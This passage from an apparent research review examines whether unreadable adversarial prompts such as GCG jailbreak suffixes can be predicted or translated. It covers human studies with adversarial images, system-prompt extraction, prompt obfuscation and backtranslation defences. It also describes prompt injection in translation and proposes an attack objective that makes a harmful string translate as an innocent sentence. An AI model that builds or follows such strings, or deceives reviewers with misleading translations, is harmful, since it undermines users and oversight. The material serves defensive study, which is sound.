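Nouns were the most common type of token at nearly every level of influence. The exception was the most influential token in base models (those without chat training), which was more often punctuation. Ordinary prompts showed broadly the same pattern. Since the punctuation usually came at the end, this is probably the last-token effect again. A full stop makes the model likely to start a new sentence, but gives almost no information about the subject.

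Melamed and colleagues also checked how often the tokens appeared in training for the two models whose training text they had, the story model and Pythia-1.4B. Most tokens in the optimised prompts were rarer in that text than those in the originals. Tokens in the optimised prompts were also spread more evenly across the vocabulary. On a scale where 1 means every token appears equally often, the optimised prompts for Pythia scored 0.93 and the originals 0.80.

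They suggest that models have learned less about rare tokens, so these tokens may give the search a stronger signal. A simpler possibility is that most tokens in the vocabulary are rare and GCG has no reason to avoid them. In either case, rare tokens have the same limits as a high perplexity score. As a separate check, they also trained probes to recognise these prompts from the models' activations.

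The extreme cases are glitch tokens, which are in a model's vocabulary but produce bizarre behaviour. When Rumbelow and Watkins (2023) asked ChatGPT to repeat " SolidGoldMagikarp", it answered "distribute", which nobody could have predicted by reading the token. Many similar tokens made a GPT-3 model evade the request or insult the user. OpenAI appeared to have fixed the problem in ChatGPT within weeks.

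### What a reader can infer without running the string

An unreadable prompt often contains words that reveal the topic of the output. Cherepanova and Zou built 20-token gibberish prompts to produce preset sentences, and on average about two of the tokens also appeared in the sentence. The Manchester Airport string includes "Airport", "building", "remain", "crack", "Wall" and "Gate", so a patient reader could nearly reconstruct the headline. Some clues are in other languages. A string that made Llama-2 write "I have to leave the office at 10:30 to be at my home" contains "office" and "leave", along with the German "musste" (had to) and "Wohn", a stem used in words for living somewhere.

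The words in a prompt can also show what type of text it is meant to produce. Prompts for sentences from Wikipedia often included "wiki" or "Wikipedia", although these words never appeared in the sentences. Prompts for headlines sometimes included "news" or "title". The models had probably seen many such pages in training, so these words make text in that style more likely.

It is much harder to tell whether the string works. The number of tokens a prompt shared with its target sentence had almost no correlation with its success (0.06, not statistically significant). Altering two or more tokens disabled over 90% of the working prompts, and reordering at least four disabled over 95%. Removing the punctuation from working prompts for Llama-2 disabled 97% of them. None of these edits would change a reader's opinion of the topic, and a broken copy can contain exactly the same keywords as the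 working string.

Some associations have no visible meaning. *Covert Trait Propagation Is Representation Alignment* (2026) describes pairs of numbers and animals that earlier work had found in language models, such as 087 with owls and 747 with eagles. If the system prompt tells the model to love one of these numbers, the model becomes more likely to name the paired animal as its favourite, though a reader would probably take the number for filler.

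These links are weak. *Subliminal Prompting Beyond Static Geometry* (Velmurugan, 2026) tested whether the numbers that an animal made more likely also made the animal more likely, using 18 animals and 1,110 numbers. The average correlation was 0.11 in Llama-3.1-8B and 0.08 in the 70B version. Two Qwen models, which split numbers into separate digits, did not show the positive association. But GCG can combine 20 tokens, and its objective rewards any association that works, whether or not a person can see it.

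A reader who correctly identifies the topic of an unreadable string may still not know what action it is meant to cause. For example, a string in an email that contains fragments of "invoice", "forward" and "account" could be meant to make an agent summarise an invoice, send it to a stranger or change the account number, since the keywords fit all three actions.

The conditions a string depends on are even harder to find. It might work only after a certain system prompt, or only when the agent has a tool for sending email. A deletion or replacement test covers only one setting, so a token that looks like filler there may be essential in another. Position alone can reverse an effect. *Meaningless Tokens, Meaningful Gains* (2025) reports that a run of meaningless tokens improved a model's maths scores when placed between the system prompt and the question, but the same kind of run at the end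 of the input made the model repeat the tokens and get every answer wrong.

### Prompts that seem unrelated to the task

If keywords reveal the topic, then a prompt without any relevant keywords should be the hardest to predict. To find such prompts, Batorski and colleagues had Qwen3.5-27B write 24 system prompts that avoided the subject of a test, and rejected any that contained forbidden words. For maths problems, these words included "number", "equation" and "calculate". They tried the prompts on part of the test data, gave the best five back to the model to vary, and repeated this for three rounds. They used a separate set of questions to choose the winner and another to calculate its final score.

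Most of these prompts were readable English about lighthouse keepers, bridges and silent bells. The table shows the average percentage of correct answers over seven tests for these prompts, the best of seven standard prompts, and PromptWizard, a method that openly optimises a prompt for the task.

| Model | Best standard prompt | PromptWizard | Off-topic prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 43.8 | 39.6 | 42.7 |
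| Llama-3.2-1B | 37.9 | 34.1 | 37.7 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 49.4 | 58.1 | 57.8 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 60.1 | 68.0 | 73.2 |

Only the largest model clearly did best with an off-topic prompt, and some of that gain may come from formatting. With the standard prompts, Qwen3.5-27B solved between 47% and 83% of the problems in GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths questions that a model of this size should solve easily. It may have lost points because its answers were cut off or badly formatted. The off-topic prompts require short answers with a fixed last line, which would help with both problems.

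The prompts are also more closely related to their tasks than they first appear. For GPQA, the hard science test, Qwen3.5-27B received a prompt that describes four coloured tiles, only one of which fits an empty slot, and asks for that tile's letter. This makes sense to anyone who knows that a question with four options comes next. A prompt for making models choose option A describes a cave in which only the first breath leaves a visible cloud. Prompts of this kind, readable but irrelevant, made Qwen3.5-27B choose A almost every time.

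An automatic check could easily miss this. The model's internal representations of the accuracy prompts were about as dissimilar to those of the task descriptions as the representations of random text were. A person reading the story of the tiles might do better than a similarity score.

The gibberish prompts are a harder test. Batorski and colleagues told the generator to make at least 65% of the tokens meaningless and to use at most about 20 ordinary English words before the rule for formatting the answer. One of the resulting prompts consists mostly of strings like "q9&1!x", with short phrases such as "Pick the mark" and "One char" in between.

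The smaller models did not match Qwen3.5-27B's gain on GPQA, from 41% to 55%. With gibberish prompts, Qwen3.5-0.8B scored 29%, compared with 37% for the best standard prompt. Llama-3.2-1B scored 29% compared with 40%, and OLMo-3-7B scored 36% compared with 34%. The scores are consistent with a test of only 90 questions, so a difference of a few points means little, though Qwen3.5-27B's 14-point gain is harder to dismiss.

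The researchers also searched for gibberish that would make the models answer wrongly. With the most effective gibberish they found, Qwen3.5-27B got 63% of the questions wrong. It got 59% to 67% wrong with the seven standard prompts, which were meant to help, so the gibberish had no clear effect. As with option A, it failed to produce the intended behaviour.

A reader could have predicted some of what these prompts do, because the scraps of English in them are instructions to give a single letter and no explanation. But the reader could not have predicted from the text that the largest model would answer more science questions correctly. Testing the prompts with the gibberish deleted would show how much of that gain came from the English and how much from the gibberish.

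Other work confirms that the size and even the direction of such effects are hard to guess. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) tested Qwen3-235B with 17 kinds of padding that contained no information about the problem. In one set-up, the model saw ten worked examples of four-digit multiplication and had an accuracy of 90.6% without padding. Adding Fibonacci numbers raised this by 1.5 points, while adding the names of animals or fruits reduced it to almost zero.

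A prompt's effect depends as much on the task as on the string. With the off-topic prompt found for GSM8K, OLMo-3-7B solved 90% of the maths problems. With the one found for medical questions, it solved 14%. The medical test is multiple choice, so its prompt may have led the model to answer with a letter instead of a number.

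## Asking people to predict the effect

Most of what researchers know about the tokens in unreadable prompts comes from strings whose output they had already seen. Someone who receives an unknown string may have to judge it without seeing its output.

The difficulty depends on what the person is trying to do. Noticing that a text is odd is easiest, since almost anyone would see that the garbled request for an account of star formation isn't normal English. Explaining its effect is harder, but someone who had read Vicuna's answer could point to "stars" and give a plausible account of why the string worked. Predicting the effect means saying, from the string alone, that the model will describe how stars form rather than correct the spelling or ask what the user meant.

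Someone deciding whether to run an unreadable string, such as a user about to paste an advertised prompt into a chatbot, needs a prediction of what it will do. No published study appears to have asked people to predict a language model's response to unreadable text prompts. The closest experiments that test prediction directly use images.

### Explaining an effect after seeing it

Rakotonirina and colleagues compared their own judgement with the results of their replacement tests. The four researchers read each string they had found on Pythia-6.9B, along with the continuation it produced, and marked individual tokens as important or unimportant. Together they labelled 1,971 tokens, in random order.

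The researchers' labels matched the test results fairly well. Tokens they marked as important had a median of 2 substitutes that left the output unchanged. For the other tokens, the paper's main text gives a median of 15, but its appendix gives 35. The higher figure is probably correct, because 15 is also the median for all tokens. The difference held both among word-like tokens (medians of 2 and 23) and among digits, symbols and code fragments (13.5 and 83), so the researchers weren't simply marking everything that looked like a word.

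On a sample of 50 tokens, all four gave the same label 63% of the time, and at least three did so 90% of the time. Choosing labels by coin toss would give 12.5% and 62.5%. Still, the four did not all agree on more than a third of the tokens, even though they could see the output.

Judging which tokens matter is much easier than predicting the output, because a reader who knows the output can tell which words to ignore. One string contains "Croat", "trainers", "Greece", "Catholics", "claim" and "independently", and Pythia continues it with "from the Greek Orthodox Church." It is easy to agree with the researchers that "Greece" is important once you have read that continuation. A person who hadn't read it might just as well expect something about Croatian Catholics, and would have no reason to ignore "trainers". The labelling task also only required people to say whether a token matters, not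 what it contributes.

### Questions cut down to nonsense

The nearest experiment with people and text predates today's chatbots. In *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult* (2018), Feng, Wallace and colleagues repeatedly deleted the least important word from a model's input for as long as the model kept its answer. Often only one or two words were left. One model was given a paragraph about Nikola Tesla and the question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?", and it correctly answered that he spent it on his Colorado Springs experiments. When the question was cut to "did", the model gave the same answer with more confidence.

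For each task, the researchers took 200 examples that the model had answered correctly. They gave the full versions to one group of crowd workers and the shortened versions to another. On reading comprehension, people's score fell from 81 to 32 out of 100, and on questions about pictures it fell from 76% to 41%. A third task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Accuracy fell by 49 points when the right answer was "follows", but by only 3 when it was "neither".

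The workers answered the questions themselves rather than guessing the model's answers. The model had answered every example correctly and gave the same answers after the cuts, so a worker who answered correctly also matched the model. The scores therefore measure how often people agree with the model without trying to predict its answers.

That attempt might not help much. One model classified "Two man is dancing on the street" as contradicting a sentence that said a well-dressed man and woman were dancing in the street. It gave the same answer when the second sentence was only the word "dancing". Most people would surely have predicted the opposite.

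Feng and colleagues also showed workers two shortened versions of the same input. One contained the words that preserved the model's answer, and the other was made by deleting words at random. Workers favoured the first version in 42% to 62% of choices, depending on the task, close to an even split. People can easily see that both versions are nonsense without noticing anything special about the one that preserves the model's answer.

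*On the Transferability of Minimal Prediction Preserving Inputs in Question Answering* (2020) reports that large-scale pretraining did not make these minimal inputs easier for people to interpret, even though one might expect models that have learned from far more text to rely on more sensible words.

### Guessing how a machine labels a picture

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture one label from a fixed list. As with text, a search can produce pictures that look meaningless but that the classifier assigns a chosen label with very high confidence. In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) tested whether people could predict these labels. They told participants about a machine that looks at pictures and sometimes gives surprising answers, then showed them pictures that had led to such answers and asked them to guess the machine's answers.

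In the basic version of the task, a participant sees a picture and two labels, one that the machine gave the picture and one that belongs to a different picture in the set. The participant tries to pick the machine's label, and would be right half the time by guessing.

The researchers used five collections of pictures. The first contained 48 abstract patterns that an evolutionary search had produced to fool AlexNet, an influential early classifier. AlexNet labelled a round golden blob "bagel", for example. The second contained pictures that look like coloured television static. The other three started from something recognisable. In one, a few altered pixels made the classifier misclassify a handwritten digit. In another, a small patch of noise in the corner of a photograph made the classifier label a subway train "milk can". The last showed computer models of objects with an added texture,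 such as an orange that the classifier labelled "power drill".

Zhou and Firestone recruited 200 people online for each experiment, except the one on objects, which had 400. They mainly reported how many participants agreed with the machine more often than chance. They gave the average rate of agreement for the first experiment, and Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) later calculated it for all the experiments in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*

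| Pictures | Task | Agreement by chance | Average agreement | Participants above chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract patterns | Choose between the machine's label and a random one | 50% | 74% | 98% |
| Abstract patterns | Choose between the machine's first and second choices | 50% | 62% | 91% |
| Abstract patterns | Choose the machine's label from 48 | 2% | 10% | 88% |
| Abstract patterns | Answer "What is this?" from the same 48 labels | 2% | 10% | 90% |
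| Television static | Match a label to one of eight pictures | 12.5% | 29% | 81% |
| Altered digits | Choose from the nine other digits | 11% | 16% | 89% |
| Photographs with a noisy patch | Choose between the machine's label and a random one | 50% | 73% | 87% |
| Objects with an added texture | Choose between the machine's label and a random one | 50% | 60% | 83% |

The test against the machine's second choice was meant to rule out a shallow strategy, such as preferring "bagel" to "pinwheel" for the golden blob just because bagels are golden. AlexNet's second choice for that picture was "pretzel", which is also golden and curved, so participants couldn't choose between them by colour alone. Agreement was lower than with random labels, but people still tended to prefer the machine's first choice for 71% of the pictures.

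People did about as well when they said what a picture looked like as when they tried to guess the machine's answer. They may have needed no insight into how the machine works, because the picture resembled the label enough for both people and the machine to choose it.

Zhou and Firestone concluded that human intuition is a reliable guide to how machines will classify adversarial images, even ones that earlier researchers had called totally unrecognisable to people.

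### How much agreement there was

Dujmović and colleagues objected to the way Zhou and Firestone measured agreement. A person who picks at random from 48 labels for each of 48 pictures will match the machine about once on average. Two matches were therefore enough to put a participant above chance, and the method also counted half of those with exactly one match. By this measure, about 45% of participants guessing at random would be counted as agreeing with the machine.

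On average, people choosing from 48 labels matched the machine on only about 5 of the 48 patterns. None of the 335 participants in the two experiments of this kind matched it on even half of the patterns.

Agreement with the machine's labels also varied between patterns. People did well on the few that plainly depicted their labels, such as one that looked like a chain-link fence, but on 21 of the 48, agreement was at or below chance. Pooling answers helped somewhat. The most popular choice among all 161 participants matched the machine's label on 12 patterns, compared with 5 for a typical individual. But a company checking suspicious prompts is unlikely to have 161 reviewers for each one.

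Both sets of figures are correct. Zhou and Firestone showed that most people know something about what the machine will answer, and the reanalysis shows how little they know. For a reviewer who has to act on a guess, an average of 10% is more useful than the finding that 88% of participants scored above chance.

### Changing the pictures and the alternatives

Dujmović and colleagues ran five experiments. In the first, people chose among four labels for each of ten of the abstract patterns. When the three wrong labels were random, people chose the classifier's label 49.8% of the time. When the wrong labels shared some visible feature with the picture, this fell to 28.5%, barely above the 25% expected by chance. For example, the classifier labelled one pattern containing a bright orange curve a volcano. The competing labels were "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp", which could also explain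 an orange curve.

The classifier, by contrast, was more than 99% confident in its answer when choosing among all 1,000 of its labels, including the three competitors. This also weakens the earlier test against the classifier's second choice, because that label had less than 1% of the probability and may not be the alternative that people find most tempting.

The choice of picture made an even bigger difference. Each label had five abstract patterns. Dujmović and colleagues asked 100 people which of the five looked most and least like the labelled object, then tested new participants on those two pictures, with random wrong labels as the alternatives. Participants agreed with the classifier well above chance on the best pictures and significantly below chance on the worst, although the classifier was equally confident about both. For the worst pictures, a reviewer would have predicted the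 classifier's label more accurately by guessing at random.

In an earlier conference paper by the same researchers, *Humans cannot decipher adversarial images* (Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers, 2019), people chose from ten labels, and agreement ranged from 5% on one abstract pattern to 59% on another.

Results conflicted for pictures that look like television static. In the original study, people did better than chance on all eight such pictures, perhaps because each contained a small, faint object visible on close inspection. Dujmović and colleagues generated new ones with a standard attack and asked people which of three matched a label. Overall agreement was at chance, and no picture scored significantly above it.

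Zhou and Firestone conjectured that if the noise in an adversarial image is visible, and the image reliably fools different classifiers, people will tend to see a resemblance to the machine's label. In their last experiment, Dujmović and colleagues used 20 images that fooled at least nine out of ten classifiers. People agreed with the machine's label more often than chance when the alternative labels were random. When the alternatives shared features with the image, agreement was slightly below chance, so people can't necessarily read an attack that works on many machines.

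The researchers chose the competing labels by eye to make the task hard, so 28.5% isn't a typical figure for human performance. But random labels make the task unrealistically easy. Someone reviewing a suspicious email has to choose between actions that seem plausible, such as summarising an invoice and forwarding it, and is unlikely to face options as different as forwarding an invoice and writing a poem.

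### Choosing is easier than naming

The same small amount of knowledge can produce very different scores, depending on how the question is asked. Suppose there are 1,000 possible labels and the viewer gets one clue from a picture, such as its colour, that fits 100 of them, including the right one. If the viewer chooses between the right label and a random wrong one, the viewer can rule out the wrong one about nine times in ten and guess otherwise, which gives a score of about 95%. If the wrong label always fits the clue too, the score drops to 50%. A viewer who has to name the label without any options must guess among 100 candidates and is right 1% of the time.

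In Zhou and Firestone's study, people scored 74% on 48 patterns when they had two labels to choose from, and 10% on the same patterns when they had 48. The researchers acknowledge that people would be unlikely to identify the labels without some idea of the options, but argue that real situations often supply those options. For example, someone who sees odd marks on a speed-limit sign knows that the machine will read some number.

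Lepori and Firestone (2020), in *Can you hear me now?*, found a similar gap with distorted speech. Earlier researchers had altered spoken commands until no listener could write them down, although a speech-recognition program could still recognise them. Lepori and Firestone made new clips by the same method, but gave listeners two answers to choose from. Listeners picked the right word to complete a familiar phrase, such as "It is no use crying over spilled", 68% of the time, and the right answer to sums such as "six minus two" 65% of the time. So people who can't transcribe a clip may still understand part of it, although these listeners were wrong about a third of the time with only two options. The phrases were also the 20 that had been easiest to recognise as speech in a previous experiment.

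In that previous experiment, listeners heard one clip at a time and judged whether it contained speech. They recognised speech in 63% of the clips that contained it, but also heard speech in 38.5% of the same clips played backwards.

Distorted speech is probably easier to understand than an unreadable prompt of the same length. Unlike a GCG string, each clip began as an English sentence, and parts of it survived the distortion.

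Predicting what an agent will do is mostly a naming task. An operator could make it easier by giving the reviewer a list of the agent's tools, which turns part of it into multiple choice. But a reviewer who correctly picks the email tool still has to work out who will receive the email and what it will contain. The list would also need an option for "nothing unusual", because many strings don't work.

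### How far pictures can stand in for text

Text will probably give similar results, because GCG doesn't require readable words, just as the search for a fooling image doesn't require a recognisable picture. Both methods produce a mixture of clear and ambiguous clues. The chain-link fence resembles the string that contained most of the words in the Manchester Airport headline, while the orange curve is more like a set of keywords that fits several different actions.

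Participants in Zhou and Firestone's experiments all knew that the machine had misclassified the pictures, so they only had to predict which wrong answer it gave, not whether an attack would work. With text, predicting whether an attack will work may be the harder part, because the strings that Cherepanova and Zou disabled with small edits look much like working ones.

Text may also be easier because a reader can look up a foreign word, recognise a piece of code, and take time over each token. Specialists might do better than the untrained online workers in these studies. Zhou and Firestone found that accuracy on the static pictures rose over the eight trials and suggested that training might help. But all eight pictures stayed on the screen and each label came up once, so people may have improved partly by ruling out pictures they had already matched.

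Firestone's group later studied whether people can tell when a machine will fail. In *When will AI misclassify?* (2023), participants looked at unaltered photographs, some of which many classifiers mislabel. A classifier might label a bird casting a shadow as a sundial. Participants accurately predicted which photographs the machines would get wrong and, in further experiments, what the wrong answers would be. They could still do this when the photographs appeared one at a time in a continuous stream, which is closer to a reviewer's job than choosing between two photographs.

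But people can understand these photographs, so they are more like a readable jailbreak than a string of gibberish. A viewer can see the bird and its shadow and imagine the mistake. Folke, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Explainable AI for Natural Adversarial Images*, report that people tend to assume an AI system makes decisions the way they do. That assumption helps with the sundial but could easily mislead someone trying to predict the effect of an unreadable prompt.

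A direct test with text would be fairly simple to run. Researchers could mix working strings with copies disabled by a small edit, and first ask people to describe the output they expect from each. They could then ask them to choose among several plausible actions and "no effect", and record each person's accuracy and confidence.

The results would need a baseline, because people also find it hard to predict a model's response to ordinary language. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), 28 people predicted GPT-4's answers to readable follow-up questions and were right 61.4% of the time. Accuracy varied from 36% to 82% across seven types of question. When participants could also read an explanation from a model, their overall accuracy rose only two points, to 63.4%, but their average confidence rose from 3.2 to 4.4 on a five-point scale. A plausible explanation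 of an unreadable prompt might likewise make a reviewer much more confident without making their predictions much more accurate.

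## Translating the string into plain language

A reviewer can ask a language model, rather than a person, what an unreadable string means. The simplest way is to have a model translate the string directly into ordinary prose. This takes a single request and need not involve the target model. The other way is to search for a readable prompt that gets the same replies from the target model as the string does, which requires someone to run the string on the target model first.

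### Strings that models can translate back

The best results for direct translation come from strings built to be translatable. Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs*, started from ordinary sentences and looked for unreadable versions that models could turn back into the originals. Their search shuffles the words of a sentence S, scatters exclamation marks among them, and then swaps tokens much as GCG does. It tries to find the string x that maximises

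Σ log P_M(S | x, t),

where t is a task such as translating x into natural language. The sum runs over a set of such tasks and over two models M, Mistral-7B and Vicuna-7B.

One of the sentences was "Carly collected 7 starfish with 5 arms each and one seastar with 14 arms." Its unreadable version contains "algebra dinner! absolutely 7 do): shortly. seastar collected" and, later, the numbers 5 and 14.

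To test whether models could interpret these strings, the researchers added them to the start of ordinary questions. One set of questions concerned 100 statements about companies and people that GPT-3.5 had invented, so that no model could answer from memory. The other set was 100 fairly easy maths problems from GSM8K. The table gives the average accuracy of five models that were not used in the search, including Llama-3-70B and GPT-4o.

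| Text before the question | Invented facts | Maths problems |
|---|---|---|
| Original sentence | 98% | 88% |
| Unreadable version | 80% | 54% |
| Shuffled words with exclamation marks | 54% | 27% |

The models clearly extracted a lot of information from the strings, but the last row shows that much of this needs no special explanation. When the words were shuffled, the models could still answer more than half of the questions about invented facts. A typical question asks which company launched a new packaging initiative, and a model can answer it by finding the only company name in the string. The maths problems are a better test because the model has to work out which number belongs to what, and accuracy on them fell by 34 points.

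Duan and colleagues also tried keeping only the most influential 70% of the tokens in each maths problem. Four models solved 12% to 25% of these shortened problems, compared with 41% to 75% of the unreadable versions. This somewhat overstates the advantage of the unreadable versions, because the cut can remove information needed for the answer, such as the number 14 in the starfish problem.

The researchers then asked for translations directly. The output matched the original sentence exactly for 56% of the invented facts and 66% of the maths problems. An automatic classifier judged that the output kept the original meaning for 86% of the facts and 65% of the maths problems. The 65% can't be quite right, since the 66% that were exact copies must have kept their meaning, but it suggests that about a third of the maths problems changed meaning in translation.

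The 80% and 54% results are for strings that the search selected because models could translate them. Duan and colleagues maximise a quantity that includes the translation task t, but GCG's usual objective does not include it. A string selected for its effect may have no readable equivalent, so these results are weak evidence of how well a model would translate a jailbreak suffix.

The strings also keep many words of the original sentence. Barring those words from the search made the results much worse. Training might help a translator, though. Models fine-tuned on unreadable maths problems solved 32% of new ones, compared with 21% for models fine-tuned on the readable versions.

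### Strings selected only for their effect

In *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing*, Ji, Hou and colleagues (2024) took ordinary GCG suffixes that had worked on Vicuna-13B and asked the same model to paraphrase the whole prompt, request and suffix together. One suffix contained fragments of "laughed" and "mathematics". Vicuna's paraphrase included a request for mathematical concepts and a humorous approach, and its reply to the original prompt had also promised mathematical equations "in a humorous way".

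To see how often this happens, the researchers showed online workers one of Vicuna's replies and two paraphrased prompts, and asked them to pick the prompt that had produced the reply. Both prompts came from the same harmful request with different suffixes. The workers were right 74% of the time with paraphrases, 68% with summaries and 62% with versions in which Vicuna had only corrected the spelling. Guessing would give 50%. Workers would score about 74% if about half of the paraphrases clearly identified their reply and they guessed on the rest.

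The researchers sorted 100 of the paraphrases by the apparent request in the suffix: an output format in 25, computer code in 23, a change of tone in 17, a role to play in 10 and another language in 8. In the other 17, Vicuna had dropped the suffix and paraphrased only the readable request. A reviewer who saw one of those 17 paraphrases without the original prompt would have no sign that anything was missing.

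None of these descriptions mentions the effect the attacker wanted, which was for Vicuna to comply instead of refusing. The paraphrases mostly didn't have that effect either. When Ji and colleagues had Vicuna answer ten paraphrased copies of each prompt and go with the majority, GCG's success rate fell from 100% to 12%. Paraphrasing is therefore useful for disarming a suffix, but the paraphrase isn't equivalent to the suffix, because it keeps the jokes and mathematics without usually making Vicuna comply.

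Paraphrasing does much less against readable attacks, which work through their meaning. *Breaking the Assumptions* reports that such attacks succeeded in 16% of conversations after rewrites that preserved their meaning, slightly more often than without the rewrites.

### Recovering hidden system prompts

Some developers want their prompts to be untranslatable. Companies often treat a chatbot's system prompt as a trade secret, but users can usually get the chatbot to reveal it. In *Prompt Obfuscation for Large Language Models*, Pape, Mavali and colleagues (2024) replaced system prompts for Llama 3.1 8B with unreadable equivalents and then tried to recover the originals.

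They first used GCG to find strings of about ten tokens that led to the same replies as the original prompt. For "Reply with a pirate accent." the search returned this:

> ScødCreatureáhnout-equ narration Speak pirate tone

The strings for a southern accent and a robotic manner also contained the words "Southern" and "robotic", so a reader can guess their effect without a translation. When the researchers changed the objective to favour less readable strings, the replies matched those of the original prompt less well, so in this experiment at least, hiding the words weakened the effect.

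So Pape and colleagues turned to embeddings. A model first uses a lookup table to convert each token into an embedding, a long list of numbers. Someone who runs the model can skip the table and feed in embeddings that correspond to no token. Pape and colleagues adjusted such embeddings to make the replies match, and got a closer match than with tokens. They made all three of their recovery attempts on these embeddings, not on the token strings.

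The first attempt required only the ability to send messages to the chatbot. The researchers used 105 questions designed to extract system prompts. With the ordinary prompts, an average of between 2.5 and 18 questions revealed the full text word for word, depending on the style the prompt asked for. None did with the vectors, and a looser criterion that required only half of the text produced one hit, which was a false alarm over the word "poetic".

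In the second attempt, the attacker had the vectors and the model's weights, and replaced each vector with the nearest token in the lookup table. The result was no more similar to the original prompt than random tokens were. Most of the tokens were the random ones the search had started from, because the vectors had not moved far enough to be closer to any other token. Relevant words such as "summary" occasionally appeared, but an attacker who didn't know the original prompt could not have known they were relevant.

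Nearest tokens can be misleading. *Prompt Waywardness* (2021) describes vectors that solve one task, with accuracy within 2% of the best vectors found, while their nearest tokens spell out a different or even contradictory task. *Towards Interpretable Soft Prompts* (2025) notes that using the nearest-token text as a prompt loses all of the vectors' benefit. *Eliciting Textual Descriptions from Representations of Continuous Prompts* (2024) explores a more promising approach, in which the model describes its own internal activations in words.

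In their third attempt, Pape and colleagues used the same access to search for a fluent prompt that produced the same replies as the vectors. When the search adjusted vectors, it again found only isolated words. It did better when it started from the nearest tokens and swapped whole tokens with GCG. One result ended "Write English in pirate accents" and another contained "southern accent please". Neither recovered the rest of the system prompt, which told the model to answer questions directly. The researchers estimate that a run of this search takes about seven hours on a GPU.

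The nearest tokens were close to random, so the words "pirate accents" were almost certainly chosen to match the replies. The attacker learned what the vectors do by observing those replies.

The token strings are the relevant case for someone reviewing emails or web pages, because an email can carry text but not embedding vectors. The vectors matter more to an auditor who suspects a company of hiding instructions in its own chatbot.

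### Searching for a readable equivalent

Nando Tezoh and colleagues offer the most successful search for readable prompts so far, and it works backwards from an answer. The first step uses a copy of Llama-3.2-1B that they had trained on reversed text. Given an answer, it writes a question from the last word to the first. The program then makes small random edits, replacing, inserting or deleting a token or two at a time. It accepts an edit that turns question q into q′ with probability

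min(1, [P(a, q′) × Q(q | q′)] / [P(a, q) × Q(q′ | q)]).

Here P(a, q) is the probability of the question multiplied by the probability of the answer given the question, and Q is the probability of proposing the edit in each direction. The program is therefore more likely to accept an edit that makes the question more fluent or the answer more probable. It accepts only about 2% of the edits it proposes.

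The resulting prompts make the wanted answer slightly less probable than the original questions do. For each of the 371 test questions, a language model compared the prompts from four methods and picked the most plausible match for the answer. It picked this method's prompt 329 times.

But a prompt can produce the same answer as the original question while asking something different. For "Roger Federer", the original question was who had won the most Wimbledon singles titles, but the search found a question about who won a best-player award in 2018. Other results differed enough from the original question to change the answer too. The question about the youngest Formula 1 champion (Sebastian Vettel) became "what is the most racing drivers worldwide today", and the model replied "Lewis Hamilton". The question about the two sides in the First World War became "was the and fought in ww1 together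 too?", and the model replied "France".

Many questions have the answer "Roger Federer", so the answer alone doesn't show which one the user asked. Having longer replies, or more of them, narrows the possibilities. GPT-4 reconstructed the prompt about star formation from 100 sampled answers. Because the Bayesian method draws random samples, an auditor could run it several times and check whether the questions it produces agree. If they all concern tennis but ask for different things, the topic is probably right, but the specific question is a guess.

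To apply this method to an unknown string, the auditor would first have to run the string and record the reply. *Defending LLMs against Jailbreaking Attacks via Backtranslation* (2024) uses the same sequence as a defence. The target model answers the original prompt, but the system withholds the answer while a language model guesses a readable prompt that could have led to it. The target model then receives the guess, and if it refuses, the system refuses the original prompt too. The guess doesn't have to be accurate in every detail, as long as it makes a harmful purpose plain enough for the target model to recognise.

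### When the translator follows the string

A model asked to translate the string may follow it instead. This can happen even with readable text. In an example from *Scaling Behavior of Machine Translation with Large Language Models under Prompt Injection* (2024), three early GPT models were asked to translate a sentence into German. The sentence told them not to translate it and to explain why veins look blue. The oldest model explained in German, incorrectly, that the blood in veins is rich in oxygen. The two newer models translated the sentence.

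Anyone who can read the original prompt will notice that an explanation of veins isn't a translation, but with an unreadable string there is nothing to compare the output with. If a model responds to the garbled star prompt with a paragraph about collapsing gas clouds, it has clearly followed the prompt instead of translating it. If it responds "Describe how stars form", it has probably translated it. But if a string makes a model write "This is a harmless request for a recipe", the output looks like a translation and may not be one.

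An attacker could aim for exactly that. Duan and colleagues' search finds strings that a model will translate as a chosen sentence S, and nothing in it requires the string to act like S. An adaptive attacker could look for a string x that maximises

log P(a | x) + log P(S | x, t),

where a is the harmful action and S is an innocent description. Duan and colleagues did not try this, and satisfying both terms may be difficult, as it was for early attackers who tried to combine a jailbreak with low perplexity. Still, a reviewer who relies on a single known translator gives the attacker a fixed target.

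Using a different model as the translator reduces the danger, since most GCG strings lose their effect on models they were not tuned for, but it can also make the translation worse. If a string works through an association peculiar to the target model, such as one between a number and an animal, another model may interpret it as only a number. The translator should have no access to tools or private data, so that the worst it can do is write something misleading.

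A chatbot's obedience to a hidden prompt can show what the prompt does, if the reviewer recognises it as obedience. In one extraction attempt, Pape and colleagues asked the chatbot with the hidden vectors to repeat all the sentences from the conversation. It answered, in broad pirate dialect, that there were no previous sentences to repeat. By the study's criteria the extraction failed, but anyone reading the reply could tell that the hidden prompt made the chatbot talk like a pirate.

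### Checking a translation

*Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues, 2025) introduces a direct way to check a model's account of something unreadable. The researchers added invented words to the vocabulary of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, and trained only the embedding vector of each word. One word made the model answer in a single sentence, another made it flatter the user, and a third made it give wrong answers. The researchers then asked Gemma what each word meant. To test a description, they put it in the prompt in place of the word and measured whether the model behaved the same way.

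On a scale where 0% is Gemma's normal behaviour and 100% is that of the training examples, the trained vectors averaged 92% across seven words. Long descriptions, which a Gemini model compiled from Gemma's answers to a dozen questions, averaged 83%. Gemma's first one-word synonym averaged 25%, and the best of its synonyms averaged 39%.

The average of 83% is impressive, but it includes one clear failure. For a word that made Gemma use "like" much more often, the vector scored 103% and the description 32%. Hewitt and colleagues suspect that Gemma's answers were full of "like" but didn't describe the behaviour. A reader couldn't have told from the description alone that it was the weak one of the seven.

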